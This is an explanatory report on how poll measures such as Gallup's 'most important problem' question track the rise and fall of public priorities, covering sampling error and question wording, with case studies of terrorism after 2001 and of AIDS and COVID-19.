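# How fast new technology risks become a public priority

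## How polls measure what the public puts first

Most Americans tell pollsters that artificial intelligence (AI) worries them. But when Gallup, the American polling company, asks people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, only about 1% give an answer to do with computers or technology of any kind. The two questions measure different things, so a risk can be widely feared for a long time while almost nobody names it as the top problem. Knowing how pollsters produce these numbers, and how much the numbers can change by chance alone, helps in judging how fast a new risk becomes a public priority.

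### Gallup's question

Every month, Gallup asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" It first asked a version of this question in September 1935, during the Great Depression, when the top answers were unemployment, the federal budget, taxes and keeping out of war. In July 2026, Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,200 adults by telephone over nineteen days, in English or Spanish. Respondents answered in their own words, without hearing a list of issues. Gallup then sorted the answers into nearly fifty categories and published a percentage for each. A reading is the percentage for one issue at one date.

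How pollsters sort answers into categories affects which problems rank highest. On Gallup's *Most Important Problem* page, the largest category in September 2026 was "The government/Poor leadership", at 30%. It combines complaints about presidents, parties and Congress, which the people who made them might not see as one problem. Climate change shares a category with pollution and other environmental issues. AI has no category of its own, and the nearest is "Advancement of computers/technology". Gallup could count an answer that AI will take people's jobs there or under "Unemployment/Jobs", and the table does not show which.

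Narrower coding gives much smaller numbers. Shin (2025), in *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, counted exact words in the open-ended answers of 10,492 people surveyed between October 2023 and May 2025. "Inflation" came first in every round but never exceeded 7.5%. "Immigration" and "illegal immigration" counted as separate answers, each under 3%. Gallup's combined category for inflation and the high cost of living stood between 8% and 16% in the first nine months of 2026. Some of that difference comes from dates and samples, but a good part comes from how each source defined the category. At the other extreme, Napolitan News Service's *In Their Own Words* (2026) used an AI tool to sort open-ended answers into groups as broad as "Iran + Foreign Policy + War".

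People may also name more than one problem. Gallup reports the share of respondents who name each problem, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. They totaled 137% in October 2026 and between 133% and 140% in every earlier month of that year. In September, the separate economic categories added up to 37%, but the net figure was 31% because it counts each person once, however many economic problems they named.

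Researchers have turned these monthly tables into long series. Heffington, Park and Williams (2019) built the Most Important Problem Dataset, which holds individual answers from 1939 to 2015 in 58 categories, along with respondents' age, party and similar details. The Comparative Agendas Project, an international group of political scientists, sorts the answers into the same policy topics it uses for laws, hearings and news coverage. Its American branch has also matched nearly 400 other survey questions to those topics, so researchers can track what people want done about an issue as well as how often they name it (Policy Agendas Project, *Policy Specific Moods Codebook*, 2023).

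Comparing such series requires checking whether they report shares of respondents or shares of responses. In a month when the percentages of respondents naming each issue sum to 137%, an issue named by 10% of respondents makes up only 7.3% of all responses. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, preferred shares of respondents because shares of responses must sum to 100%, so one issue's gain lowers the others' shares even when nobody has stopped naming them.

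In 2025, Gallup asked a similar question of about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries. According to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026), Americans put politics first, and people in only eight other countries did the same. US poll results may therefore be a poor guide to how a new risk would compete for attention elsewhere.

### Sampling error at one percent

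New risks spend most of their lives at the bottom of the table, where the numbers are least reliable relative to their size. Take a poll of 1,000 people in which ten name an issue, a reading of 1%. For a purely random sample the standard error, which is the typical distance between a poll's percentage and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n the number of people. With p = 0.01 and n = 1,000 it comes to 0.31 percentage points. The customary 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 0.6 points, so the poll is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%. (An exact calculation, which suits such small counts better, gives 0.5% to 1.8%.)

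Real polls have wider margins of error than purely random samples. Gallup weights its respondents to match the population on age, education, region, party and several other traits, and weighting adds noise. For its 1,200 interviews in July 2026, Gallup gives a margin of ±4 points at the widest, compared with ±2.8 for a purely random sample of that size. Squaring the ratio of these margins shows that the 1,200 interviews carry roughly as much information as 600 random ones. For a poll of 1,000 with the same loss of precision, the margin around a 1% reading grows to about ±0.9 points, nearly as large as the reading itself.

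Suppose the share of people naming an issue rises from 0.5% one month to 1% the next. In a poll of 1,000, that is an increase from five people to ten, which a headline could truthfully report as a doubling. The standard error of the difference between two polls is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, here √(0.22² + 0.31²), or 0.39 points, so the rise is 1.3 standard errors. If public opinion had not changed, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide, in either direction, about one time in five. With Gallup's weighting, it would do so more than one time in three.

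Rounding also makes small categories harder to track. Gallup prints whole numbers and uses an asterisk for any category under 0.5%. In the July table, after weighting, terrorism had seven mentions and appears as 1%, while drugs had six and technology had three, and both appear as asterisks. One respondent can therefore determine whether a category gets an asterisk or 1%. In 2026 the technology category had an asterisk in March, 1% in April, asterisks from May to July, and 1% from August to October. Because 0.5% and 1.4% both appear as 1%, an issue's share could also nearly triple without changing the printed table.

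Pooling six monthly polls of 1,000 interviews each, weighted as Gallup weights them, reduces the margin of error around a 1% reading to about 0.4 points. The alternative is to wait for a change too large to be chance. An issue at 1% would have to reach about 3% in the next month's poll to be distinguishable from sampling error. For example, Gallup's *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reported that 20% of Americans named immigration as the top problem in February 2026, up from 10% in January, a gap of more than four standard errors.

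### Salience and concern

The share of people who name an issue without prompting measures its salience, or how readily it comes to mind as important. Concern is the worry people report when a pollster names the issue for them. The two can differ widely, as they do for healthcare. Each March, Gallup also asks people how much they worry about each of a set of issues. In 2026, 61% worried a great deal about healthcare, ten points more than about any other issue on the list, the insurance agency Word & Brown (2026) reported. In the same month, 3% named healthcare in answer to the open question.

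Most of the gap arises because the two formats differ in how many issues a person can choose. In a worry question, a person can say she worries a great deal about a dozen things without having to choose between them. According to an explainer by political scientists at Good Authority (2024), this is the main weakness of asking about issues one at a time, since a respondent can call every issue very important. In the open question each person gives one answer, or perhaps two, so issues that come second or third in most people's minds get very few mentions. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found the same pattern in October. Healthcare and the war with Iran stood near the top of the issues that voters rated important to their vote, but in that month's open question healthcare had 5% and the war 4%.

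A risk with high concern and near-zero salience is therefore unsurprising. Concern is easier to raise than salience, and it can double while salience stays the same. A forecast that "the public will care about" a risk cannot be checked until the forecaster says whether "care" means concern or salience.

### Open questions and list questions

A list question falls between the two. The pollster asks for the most important problem, as Gallup does, but offers issues to choose from. Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested the effect of offering a list in *Problems in the Use of Survey Questions to Measure Public Opinion*, published in *Science* in 1987. They split a national sample of about 350 people at random. Half heard Gallup's open question, and the other half heard the same question followed by four problems that people rarely volunteer (the energy shortage, the quality of public schools,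 legalised abortion and pollution) and an invitation to name a different problem if they preferred.

Of the people asked the open question, 2.4% named any of the four problems, while 60% of those given the list chose one. The quality of public schools got 1% with the open question and 32% with the list, pollution 1% and 14%, abortion 0% and 8%, and the energy shortage 0% and 6%. Each half had fewer than 200 people, so any single figure could be off by several points, but sampling error cannot explain the gap between 2.4% and 60%. The list question also invited people to name some other problem, but most still chose one of the four.

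Open questions and lists can both misrepresent people's views. In another question, Schuman and Scott asked which national or world event or change of the previous fifty years had been the most important. About 1% of people volunteered the invention of the computer, while about 30% chose it from a list of five. The most likely explanation is that many people thought the computer mattered enormously but did not think of it as an "event or change" until they saw it on the list. Lists can mislead by leaving things out. In 1979, Schuman and Stanley Presser asked what people most want in a job, and nearly 60% of the open answers fitted none of the five options in the list version of the question. Bit by Bit's *Wiki surveys* describes this experiment.

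A pollster who adds a new risk to a list can expect it to get a share many times larger than it would in an open question, immediately and without any change in public opinion. In a 2026 survey by Research!America, an American group that campaigns for medical research, 14.5% of people chose climate change from a list as one of their top three issues (*In your opinion, which of the following are the most serious issues*). Gallup's open question that year had 1% for climate change, pollution and the environment combined. Allowing three choices accounts for some of the difference, and the list accounts for much of the rest. Neither figure is wrong, but a chart that went from Gallup's figure to Research!America's would show a surge in concern that never happened.

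A change in question format can make even a single pollster's results hard to compare over time. Until June 2025 YouGov, which polls online panels, asked for the most important issue in two steps. People rated how important each issue was to them, then chose among those they had rated equally important. Since then YouGov has shown everyone the whole list at once, so an issue that once had to get through the rating step now competes directly with every other issue. YouGov's *Which of these is the most important issue for you?* records this change and the relabelling of some options, such as "The environment" to "Climate change and the environment" and "The economy" to "Jobs and the economy". A jump or drop in the middle of 2025 may come from the new format, the new labels or a change in public opinion, and the published series doesn't show which. It is safest to treat the results before and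 after the change as two separate series and not to calculate a rate of change between them.

### Importance and how badly things are going

Even a series with no such break has a deeper ambiguity. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien argues, in a 2003 working paper and a much-cited 2005 article in *Electoral Studies*, that "most important problem" conflates an issue's importance, meaning the weight a person gives it, with its problem status, meaning the distance between what the person wants and what she is getting. On his account, the most important problem is the issue for which the product of the two is largest.

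Suppose someone gives national defence a weight of 0.5 and schools a weight of 0.2. She is nearly content with defence, which is at a distance of 1 from what she wants, and unhappy with schools, which are at a distance of 4. Multiplying weight by distance gives 0.5 for defence and 0.8 for schools, so she names schools, though she cares more than twice as much about defence. If schools improve, she may name defence instead, and the poll figure for defence will rise even though neither defence nor her view of it has changed.

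Wlezien then estimated how much this matters in practice, using Gallup's yearly figures from 1973 to 2000. He measured the state of the economy with an index of leading economic indicators, and foreign threats by the share of Americans who disliked Russia minus the share who liked it. Together the two measures accounted for about 73% of the variation in mentions of the economy, just under 60% for foreign affairs and about 68% for all other problems. The last figure matters most for a new risk, which would be counted among the other problems. When the economy got worse, mentions of those problems fell by almost exactly as much as economic mentions rose. An issue with few mentions can therefore lose half of them in an unrelated recession, and can gain mentions when the economy improves.

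He also tested whether the remaining variation reflected importance. If it did, politicians should follow public opinion on defence spending more closely in years when more people named defence. Adding the raw mentions did not improve his model. After he removed the effect of problem status, the measure came close to statistical significance for politicians (p = 0.07) but did not help explain the public's own reactions to spending.

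These measures are crude. Dislike of Russia is a poor proxy for all foreign threats, and the survey stopped asking about it in 1994, so Wlezien used that year's value through 2000. With only 28 yearly observations, the exact shares are not very reliable. The direction of the finding is more credible, because the question asks about a "problem" and it would be strange if answers did not reflect how bad conditions were.

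Pollsters in Britain often ask for the most important "issue" instead of the most important "problem". Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, compared the two wordings on British data and found the answers strikingly similar. The "issue" version may come slightly closer to measuring importance, but it too mostly follows how badly things are going, and they concluded that a good measure of importance "remains elusive". Changing the wording therefore failed to get round Wlezien's own objection. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, found a further complication in the 2005 British Election Study: some people seem to report what tops the national agenda rather than what matters most to them. Issues that were prominent in that year's campaign were often mentioned by people with no special knowledge of them.

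The objection matters less for the study of new risks than for the study of voting, where a researcher needs to know how much weight each voter gives an issue. In ordinary speech, "a public priority" means something close to "how badly people think this is going, times how much they care." But this measure puts any risk whose harm lies mostly in the future at a disadvantage, because people may think such a risk hugely important and still not count it as a problem facing the country *today*.

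*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities* (Yeager, Larson and colleagues, 2011) showed how much the wording of the question can affect the answers. In experiments inside national surveys, about 1% of people asked the traditional question named global warming or the environment. Others were asked to name the most important problem the world will face in the future if nothing is done to stop it. About a quarter of them named global warming or the environment, more than named any other problem. Both questions were open, so respondents did not choose from a list. The new wording steers people towards slow dangers that can still be stopped, so it would be a mistake to treat 25% as the real salience of climate change, but the result does make it harder to treat 1% as proof of indifference.

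### Terms for a rise and a fall

The terms below describe how an issue's standing changes across these readings. Most of the examples come from Gallup's 2026 tables, and several follow one issue, "War in the Middle East", through the months after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger event | A sudden, visible event that draws attention to a risk | The strikes of February 28, twelve days after Gallup's February interviews ended |
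| Speed of rise | Change in an issue's readings per month between its starting level and its peak | Under 0.5% in February to 8% in April: about 4 points a month |
| Peak | The highest reading one issue reached | 8%, in April |
| Time to half | Time from the peak to half of it | 8% in April to 4% in June: two months |
| Ceiling | The highest peak among issues of a given kind | Among single economic complaints from January to September, 16%, for the cost of living |
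| Reference class | The past cases judged similar enough to a new one to predict it | For a new epidemic, AIDS and COVID-19 |
| Base rate | How often an outcome occurred in the reference class | If 3 of 12 past risks had passed 10%, a base rate of 25% (invented figures) |

How fast a concern rises and how long it lasts need separate measures, because one may not predict the other. Gallup's net figure for all economic problems rose from 16% in July 2007 to 86% in February 2009, during the worst of the financial crisis. That is 3.7 points a month, about as fast as concern about the war with Iran rose. The economic figure then took more than five years, until July 2014, to fall to half its peak.

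Errors in the poll readings carry over into these measures. A peak is the highest of several noisy readings, so on average it overstates how high the issue really stood, and by a good deal for small issues. Monthly polls miss whatever happens between them. A fall can also reverse. The war was back at 7% in September before it dropped to 4% in October, so anyone who concluded in June that it had faded would have been too early. A ceiling is only the highest mark so far, and the next case can exceed it.

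Choosing a reference class can introduce a different kind of error, because no formula determines the choice. A forecaster could group AI with technologies that frightened people, threats that killed many Americans in a short time, or slow changes to work and the economy. Each group has its own base rate, so two forecasters who agree about every poll can still make very different forecasts if they choose different groups.

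## Terrorism after September 2001

On September 11, 2001, members of al-Qaeda, an Islamist group led by Osama bin Laden, hijacked four airliners and killed almost 3,000 people in New York, Washington and Pennsylvania. Gallup had finished interviewing for its September poll the night before the attacks, and no respondent named terrorism as the country's most important problem. In the next poll, on October 11–14, 46% did, and no new risk has risen faster on Gallup's question.

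### The rise

Two related answers rose at the same time, fear of war from 1% to 10% and national security from under 0.5% to 8%. Gallup found that 64% of Americans named terrorism, war or national security in October. The table shows these answers over the next five months, along with Gallup's net figure for all economic problems.

| Poll | Terrorism | Fear of war | National security | Sum of the three | Economic problems (net) |
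|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 7–10, 2001 | none | 1% | under 0.5% | about 1% | 39% |
| October 2001 | 46% | 10% | 8% | 64% | 20% |
| November 2001 | 37% | 13% | 9% | 59% | 24% |
| December 2001 | 24% | 17% | 6% | 47% | 30% |
| January 2002 | 23% | 8% | 4% | 35% | 33% |
| February 2002 | 24% | 9% | 8% | 41% | 40% |
| March 2002 | 22% | 12% | 6% | 40% | 29% |

The 46% may understate the peak, because Gallup did not ask the open question in the month after the attacks. It did ask how worried people were that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism. Gallup's *Terrorism* reports that 58% were very or somewhat worried on the day of the attacks, 49% ten days later, 59% on October 5–6 and 51% on October 11–14. Worry was already falling when Gallup asked the open question in October, so the share naming terrorism could have been higher a week earlier.

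Mentions of economic problems fell the most in percentage points, from 39% in September to 20% in October, although most Americans came to agree that the country was in a recession that year. Other domestic problems fell even more in proportion. Education went from 11% to 3%, crime from 7% to 1%, and dissatisfaction with the government from 6% to 1%. The percentages in Gallup's table added up to 125% in September and 108% in October, so people were also giving fewer answers each. Wlezien had found that a worsening economy pushes other problems out of people's answers, but in 2001 an outside shock pushed out the economy while it was getting worse. By February 2002 economic mentions were back at 40%.

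Gillespie, in *Terrorism Reaches Status of Korean and Vietnam Wars as Most Important Problem*, a Gallup report from November 2001, compared the new readings with the 50% to 60% of Americans who had named those two wars in 1951 and 1967. Whether terrorism matched them depends on how answers are grouped. Terrorism alone, at 46%, fell short. But Gallup's historical list puts Vietnam, war, peace and terrorism in one category, so the fairer figure for 2001 is 64%, against 56% in September 1951 and 69% in August 1966. Gallup warns that its coding changed over the decades and that such figures are rough. The wars held the public's attention for much longer. Mentions of Vietnam averaged at least 40% in every year from 1966 to 1969 (Gallup, 2004), while terrorism fell below 40% within a month of its peak.

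### The decline

Terrorism fell from 46% in October 2001 to 23% in January 2002, a time to half of three months. It was already at 24% in December, which is indistinguishable from 23%, so nearly all of the drop took place in eight weeks. The figure then hardly changed until spring.

The combined share of Americans naming terrorism, war or national security took nine months to halve. It was still 40% in March and, according to Gallup (2002), nearly half in June, before it dropped to 30% in July. Counting all three answers instead of terrorism alone therefore triples the measured time to half, even though the interviews are the same.

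After the first winter the decline was slow and uneven. Terrorism stood at 19% in September 2002, and Gallup first found it below 10% in April 2003, when the Iraq War and the economy had become the main worries. If it had kept halving every three months, it would have been under 1% by then. It rose to 12% that September and to 19% a year later, fell to 7% by July 2006 and was at 11% on the fifth anniversary of the attacks. Gallup's *Americans' Worry About Terrorism Nears 5-Year Low* (2009) shows that it stayed in single digits from November 2006, and by June 2009 it was at 1%.

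Fewer than 0.5% of respondents named terrorism in August 2026, and 1% did in September, the month of the 25th anniversary of the attacks. Concern has fallen much less. In 2021, 36% of Americans were worried that they or a relative would become a victim of terrorism, about the same share as in late November 2001. Pew Research Center's *How views of the problems facing the nation have shifted over time* (2026) reports that 36% called domestic terrorism a very big problem when asked about it directly in April 2026.

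### Later attacks

Terrorism rose several more times, never to half of its 2001 peak.

| Event | Reading before | Highest reading after | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid train bombings, March 2004 (191 killed) | 10% | 13%, April 2004 | 19% in September, 13% in November |
| London bombings, July 2005 (52 killed) | 8% | 17%, July 2005 | 7% a year later |
| Failed bombing of a flight to Detroit, December 2009 (none killed) | about 1% in mid-2009 | 8%, January 2010 | 1% by August 2010 |
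| Rise of ISIS, summer 2014 | about 1% | 4%, September 2014 | 2% in January 2015 |
| *Charlie Hebdo* attack in Paris and hostage killings in Syria, early 2015 | 2% | 8%, February 2015 | 2% to 6% until November |
| Paris and San Bernardino attacks, November and December 2015 | 3% | 16%, December 2015 | 9% in January, 4% in June 2016 |

In September 2014 Gallup observed that each spike since 2001 had been smaller than the one before, with readings of 46%, 19%, 17%, 8% and 4%. Within fifteen months, readings had reached 8% and then 16%. The earlier spikes probably shrank as much because of the events themselves as because the public was getting used to terrorism, since the smallest ones followed a bomb that failed and killings that took place abroad.

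Riffkin (2015), in *Americans Name Terrorism as No. 1 U.S. Problem*, linked the 19% of 2004 to the Madrid bombings, but the monthly readings do not fit that explanation well. Gallup's March poll ended on the day of the bombings, and a month later the share naming terrorism had risen three points, barely more than chance could produce. It reached 19% in September, in the middle of a presidential campaign. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes the rise to official warnings of an imminent attack before the election. The share fell to 16% in October and 13% in November (Gallup, 2004).

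The evidence from the London bombings is clearer. Gallup interviewed people on July 7–10, 2005, starting on the day of the attack, and mentions of terrorism doubled from the month before. CBS News' *Poll* (2005) found nearly the same rise, from 6% to 15%.

The December 2015 spike was the largest of these, and it displaced mentions of the economy as the 2001 attacks had. Economic mentions dropped from 39% in November to 21%, then climbed back to 39% by February. Riffkin attributed the drop to terrorism temporarily occupying people's minds rather than to a change in their view of the economy. The quick recovery supports that interpretation.

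The rise was much larger among Republicans, however. Between November and December, the share naming terrorism went from 4% to 24% among Republicans and from 3% to 9% among Democrats. The gap was similar in April 2004, at 22% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats, but in March 2002 Gallup had found little difference between the parties on terrorism, war and national security combined. When one party accounts for most of a spike, the national figure can rise only so far. Even if half of all Republicans had named terrorism in 2015 and the other groups had not changed, the total would have stayed well under 46%.

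### Worry without salience in 2014

In 2014 ISIS (the Islamic State) seized territory in Iraq and Syria and beheaded two American journalists. Gallup's *Americans' Views of Terrorism as a Problem Facing the Nation* reports several polls from that September. In a Washington Post/ABC News poll, 91% called ISIS a very or somewhat serious threat to vital American interests. NBC News and the Wall Street Journal found that 47% thought the country was less safe than before the 2001 attacks, the highest share since they began asking in 2002. In the same week, 4% of Gallup's respondents named terrorism as the country's most important problem, up from about 1%.

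The share of Americans who worried "a great deal" about a future terrorist attack rose from 39% in March 2014 to 51% in March 2015. Terrorism then ranked third among fifteen concerns (Gallup, 2015). Yet this increase barely showed in answers to the open question, where 3% named terrorism in the poll of November 4–8, 2015, days before the Paris attacks.

Gallup's explanation resembles Wlezien's distinction between how important an issue is and how badly it is going. In January 2014 Americans rated terrorism well above the average issue in importance, but it was one of the two issues they were least dissatisfied with. That year 69% were satisfied with the country's security from terrorism, and by 2016, after the attacks in Paris and San Bernardino, that had fallen to 43%.

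This account fits 2014 and 2015 but not 2001. Three days after the September 11 attacks, 88% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence that the government could protect them. Satisfaction with the country's direction rose from 43% just before the attacks to 67% in October, the same month that 46% named terrorism. Apparently, people can trust their government to deal with a threat and still put that threat first if it is large enough.

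### Earlier attacks and what set 2001 apart

Terrorists had attacked Americans several times in the decade before. In 1993 Islamist extremists set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center and killed six people. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh, an American, killed 168 with a bomb outside a federal building in Oklahoma City. In 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed 224 people, most of them Africans. Yet Gallup reports that from 1939 until early September 2001, too few people ever named terrorism for the pollster to give it its own category.

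This evidence has gaps because Gallup began asking the open question every month only in March 2001. Its list of polls that paired the question with a follow-up about the political parties has none between January and September 1993, or between January 1995 and May 1996. Gallup may have asked the open question alone at other times, but the polls could have missed a spike of a few months. Gun violence had a spike about that short, reaching 10% in May 1999, a month after the Columbine school shooting, and falling to 1% by the following January.

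Gallup did measure concern about terrorism, which rose and faded. *American Public Opinion About Terrorism* (Carroll 2005) reports that a few days after the Oklahoma City bombing, 42% were worried that they or a relative would become a victim, and 89% expected similar violence elsewhere in the country. The share who were worried fell to 35% a year later and 24% by April 2000. But it was also 35% in late November 2001, between a poll in which 37% of Americans named terrorism as the top problem and one in which 24% did. The difference between 2001 and the 1990s was therefore that people in 2001 saw terrorism as a problem for the country, not that they were more afraid for themselves and their families.

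The most obvious reason is the scale of the 2001 attacks. They killed about seventeen times as many people as the Oklahoma City bombing, and according to the Cato analysis, almost no other terrorist act has been even a tenth as destructive. The number of attacks seems to matter much less. In the 1970s terrorists carried out 60 to 70 attacks a year on American soil, most of them bombings, and killed 72 people over the decade, but terrorism never had its own line in Gallup's tables. For attacks smaller than those of 2001, though, the death toll is a poor guide to public concern. A failed bomb on a plane to Detroit raised the reading by about seven points, while the Madrid bombings, which killed 191 people, raised it by three.

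Location may explain some of that difference, since the plane was approaching an American city. The 2005 polls are hard to compare because the British category was much broader. After the London bombings, MORI (2005) found that 40% of people in Britain named defence, foreign affairs or terrorism as the single most important issue, against the 17% of Americans who named terrorism. The British category probably included the war in Iraq, and in the CBS News poll Iraq and terrorism together had 37% in the United States. The London bombings also changed American opinion far more than the Madrid bombings had, though both attacks were in Europe.

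The Cato analysis gives more weight to the nature of the enemy. It argues that Islamist terrorism kept frightening people after the fear from Oklahoma City had worn off because it seemed to belong to a large, hidden, foreign conspiracy, much as domestic communism had during the Cold War. That could explain why worry lasted after 2001. It does less to explain salience, because the attackers of 1993 and 1998 were also foreign Islamists.

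The effect of the government's response is the hardest to isolate. The United States began bombing Afghanistan on October 7, 2001, four days before Gallup's October interviews, so the 46% reflects both the attacks and the start of a war. The share of Americans who thought more terrorism was likely within weeks rose from 66% in late September to 83% on the day the bombing began. *Post-9/11 Terrorism Threats, News Coverage, and Public Perceptions in the United States* (Nacos, Bloch-Elkon and Shapiro, 2007) found that news coverage of official alerts and al-Qaeda's messages significantly affected how threatened the public felt in the following years. According to the Cato analysis, officials were mostly responding to fears that the public already had.

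The September 2004 reading rose without an attack on American soil, which favors the first view. But by then Americans had already lived through the attacks of 2001. In August 1998 the Clinton administration answered the embassy bombings with missile strikes on Afghanistan and Sudan. On the day of the strikes, 32% of Americans were worried about becoming victims of terrorism. In the next poll on Gallup's list, in January 1999, terrorism still had too few mentions to get its own category.

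## Two new diseases: AIDS in the 1980s and COVID-19 in 2020

The attacks of September 2001 took one morning, and Gallup measured the public response a month later. Cases of a new disease instead build up over weeks or years, and at some point the public may begin to see the disease as a national problem. Public concern about AIDS and COVID-19 grew at very different speeds. Doctors first described AIDS in June 1981, and eleven years later 3% of Americans named it as the country's most important problem. For COVID-19, the share reached 45% less than four months after the first reported cases in China.

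### Four years of light coverage

In 1991 the communication researchers Everett Rogers, James Dearing and Soonbum Chang published *AIDS in the 1980s*, a monograph on how the disease became a public issue in the United States. They built five monthly series covering the 91 months from June 1981 to December 1988. The first counted 6,694 news stories in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post*, the *Los Angeles Times* and the evening newscasts of ABC, CBS and NBC. The others tracked 1,084 questions about AIDS in 110 national polls, 1,314 articles about it in four medical and science journals, cases reported to the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), and federal spending on AIDS research, education and testing.

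Coverage in the six outlets rose and fell together, so one monthly total describes all six fairly well. The researchers divided that total into four periods.

| Period | Stories per month, six outlets combined | What opened the period |
|---|---|---|
| June 1981 to April 1983 ("initial") | about 3 | First medical report of the disease |
| May 1983 to June 1985 ("science") | about 23 | Press release on spread through household contact |
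| July 1985 to January 1987 ("human") | 112 | Rock Hudson's illness, then Ryan White's exclusion from school |
| February 1987 to December 1988 ("political") | 168 | Proposal for widespread blood testing |

The boundaries come from a Chow test, which checks whether two separate lines fit a series significantly better than one. The break in July 1985 was by far the clearest, with a test statistic of 21.6 against about 9 for each of the other two. The six outlets together ran about 14 stories a month before that break and 143 after it.

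By July 1985 the epidemic was four years old and doctors had diagnosed more than 10,000 Americans. Several discoveries that now seem important had received little coverage. Officials announced in December 1982 that the blood supply carried the disease, and in January 1983 that heterosexual contact could transmit it. Scientists identified the virus in 1984 and had a blood test by early 1985. Coverage did surge after misleading medical news in May 1983, when a press release for an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* suggested that "routine household contact" might spread AIDS. The six outlets ran 62 stories the next month, more than in the first 23 months of the epidemic combined.

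The *New York Times* and the presidency usually help to set the news agenda, but both stayed mostly silent on AIDS early in the epidemic. The *New York Times* first put AIDS on its front page in May 1983, a year after the *Los Angeles Times*. One of its former editors had considered stories about gay people unsuitable for the paper, and for the first five years of the epidemic the paper refused to print the word "gay" outside quotations. President Ronald Reagan gave no speech on AIDS until May 1987, when the CDC had counted 35,121 cases.

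### Rock Hudson and Ryan White

On July 25, 1985, a hospital in Paris disclosed that the film star Rock Hudson had AIDS. He died on October 2. In August a second story broke, about Ryan White, a 13-year-old with AIDS in Indiana. His right to attend school was in dispute until a hearing officer ruled in his favor that November.

Rogers, Dearing and Chang concluded that White did more than Hudson to change coverage of AIDS, although most accounts credit Hudson. They counted 74 stories about Hudson in five months and 117 about White in four. Together these made up about 3% of all the AIDS stories in the study, so they directly account for little of the increase. The researchers argued that Hudson and White changed how editors saw AIDS, from a scientific story and a story about gay men to a disease that could reach their middle-class readers.

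This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for ranking White above Hudson is weak. The two stories began a month apart, too close for monthly counts to separate their effects, and the number of stories about a person does not measure how many other stories he prompted. The evidence for when coverage jumped is much stronger. Reported cases were growing steadily in 1985, and steady growth does not produce a tenfold jump in coverage within a few months.

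Coverage then stayed high for years, which is unusual. The researchers sorted the stories into thirteen topics and found that when one faded, another tended to replace it. Biomedical findings dominated at the start. Famous patients and children with AIDS came next, and in the last period government policy had almost twice as many stories as medicine. The sorting was rough, as five coders agreed on 67% of a test sample. *Covering the Epidemic*, a study of coverage from 1985 to 1996 by the American health policy organization KFF, found a similar drift from science in the early years towards celebrities later on.

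### Did case numbers drive the news?

Monthly coverage and monthly cases had a correlation of 0.73 over the whole period. This is weak evidence that editors were responding to the epidemic's growth, because any two series that both rise for seven years will correlate. Rogers, Dearing and Chang therefore converted the rising series, including coverage and cases, into month-to-month changes, then tested for what economists call Granger causality. One series "Granger-causes" another if the past values of both predict the second series better than its own past values alone.

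Past case numbers explained a further 28% of the variation in coverage, but most of the effect was negative. In the fullest model, the coefficients on cases were −0.47 for one month earlier, +0.28 for ten months earlier and −0.43 for thirteen months earlier. An unusually large rise in cases therefore tended to precede a month of weaker coverage, which the researchers took as a sign that coverage lagged behind the epidemic. Case numbers did not significantly predict journal articles, poll questions or federal spending.

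They concluded that the severity of the epidemic had very little impact on the other series. That is a little stronger than their own figure of 28% allows, but they found no evidence that rising cases increased coverage after the first two years. In those two years, they found that more cases led to more coverage a month later, and that coverage had a larger effect on cases. Coverage may have led local doctors and health departments to report more cases, but the evidence covers only 23 months and 59 stories.

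The researchers chose which time lags to include in the test by looking at the same data they then tested, and they ran twenty such models, so some of the significant results probably arose by chance. The spending figures were annual totals divided by twelve, which makes them nearly useless for detecting monthly effects. The test is therefore weak evidence that media coverage had no overall influence on federal spending.

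### How high AIDS rose

The monograph has no monthly measure of public opinion because pollsters did not ask about AIDS regularly. National polls included no AIDS questions between late August 1983 and the end of June 1985, when news coverage was also light. News organizations sponsored 68 of the 110 polls, so pollsters mostly did not measure public opinion until newsrooms took an interest in AIDS. The effect of Rock Hudson's illness on the public's priorities is unknown because nobody had recorded them beforehand.

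By mid-1983, 92% of Americans had heard of AIDS. The share who named it the country's most important health problem was 31% in late 1985, 33% in late 1986 and 70% in April 1987. The polls may have worded the question differently, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 37-point gap. The "slow rise" of AIDS was therefore several years of low or unmeasured priority, followed by a jump that took about half a year at most. The jump came during the controversy over compulsory testing, about eighteen months after Hudson's death.

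Gallup first asked its own version of the question, about the "most urgent health problem", in October 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) reported that 68% named AIDS, 14% cancer and 7% heart disease, but Gallup (2020) later listed the AIDS figure as 62%. Gallup (2020) also described the 69% who named COVID-19 or viruses in November 2020 as a clear record, but the two diseases would be roughly tied if the 1987 figure was 68%.

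Concern about AIDS declined slowly. According to Gallup, the share of answers naming AIDS fell to 45% in May 1991, then recovered to 55% that November, a week after the basketball player Magic Johnson announced that he had HIV. It was 41% in March 1992 and 29% in October 1997. Gallup did not ask between those last two dates, so the share took somewhere between four and a half and ten years to fall to half its peak. By September 2000 it was 18%. KFF's *HIV/AIDS at 30* attributes the loss of urgency to better understanding of the disease and to new treatments. Treatment cannot explain the first part of the fall, because cases and deaths were still rising in the early 1990s and the effective drug combinations arrived only around 1996. Competition from other health concerns explains more of it, as health care costs rose from 1% of answers in 1987 to 30% in 1992.

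AIDS barely appeared in answers to the question about the country's most important problem. *Attitudes toward the most important problem facing the country*, from the Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics, compiles twenty Gallup polls from October 1982 to January 1997. AIDS first has a figure in May 1989, at 1%. It peaked at 3% in March 1992 and was under 0.5% by May 1996. AIDS is not listed for the poll of April 10–13, 1987, although 70% called it the top health problem that month. The smallest figure listed for that poll is 3%.

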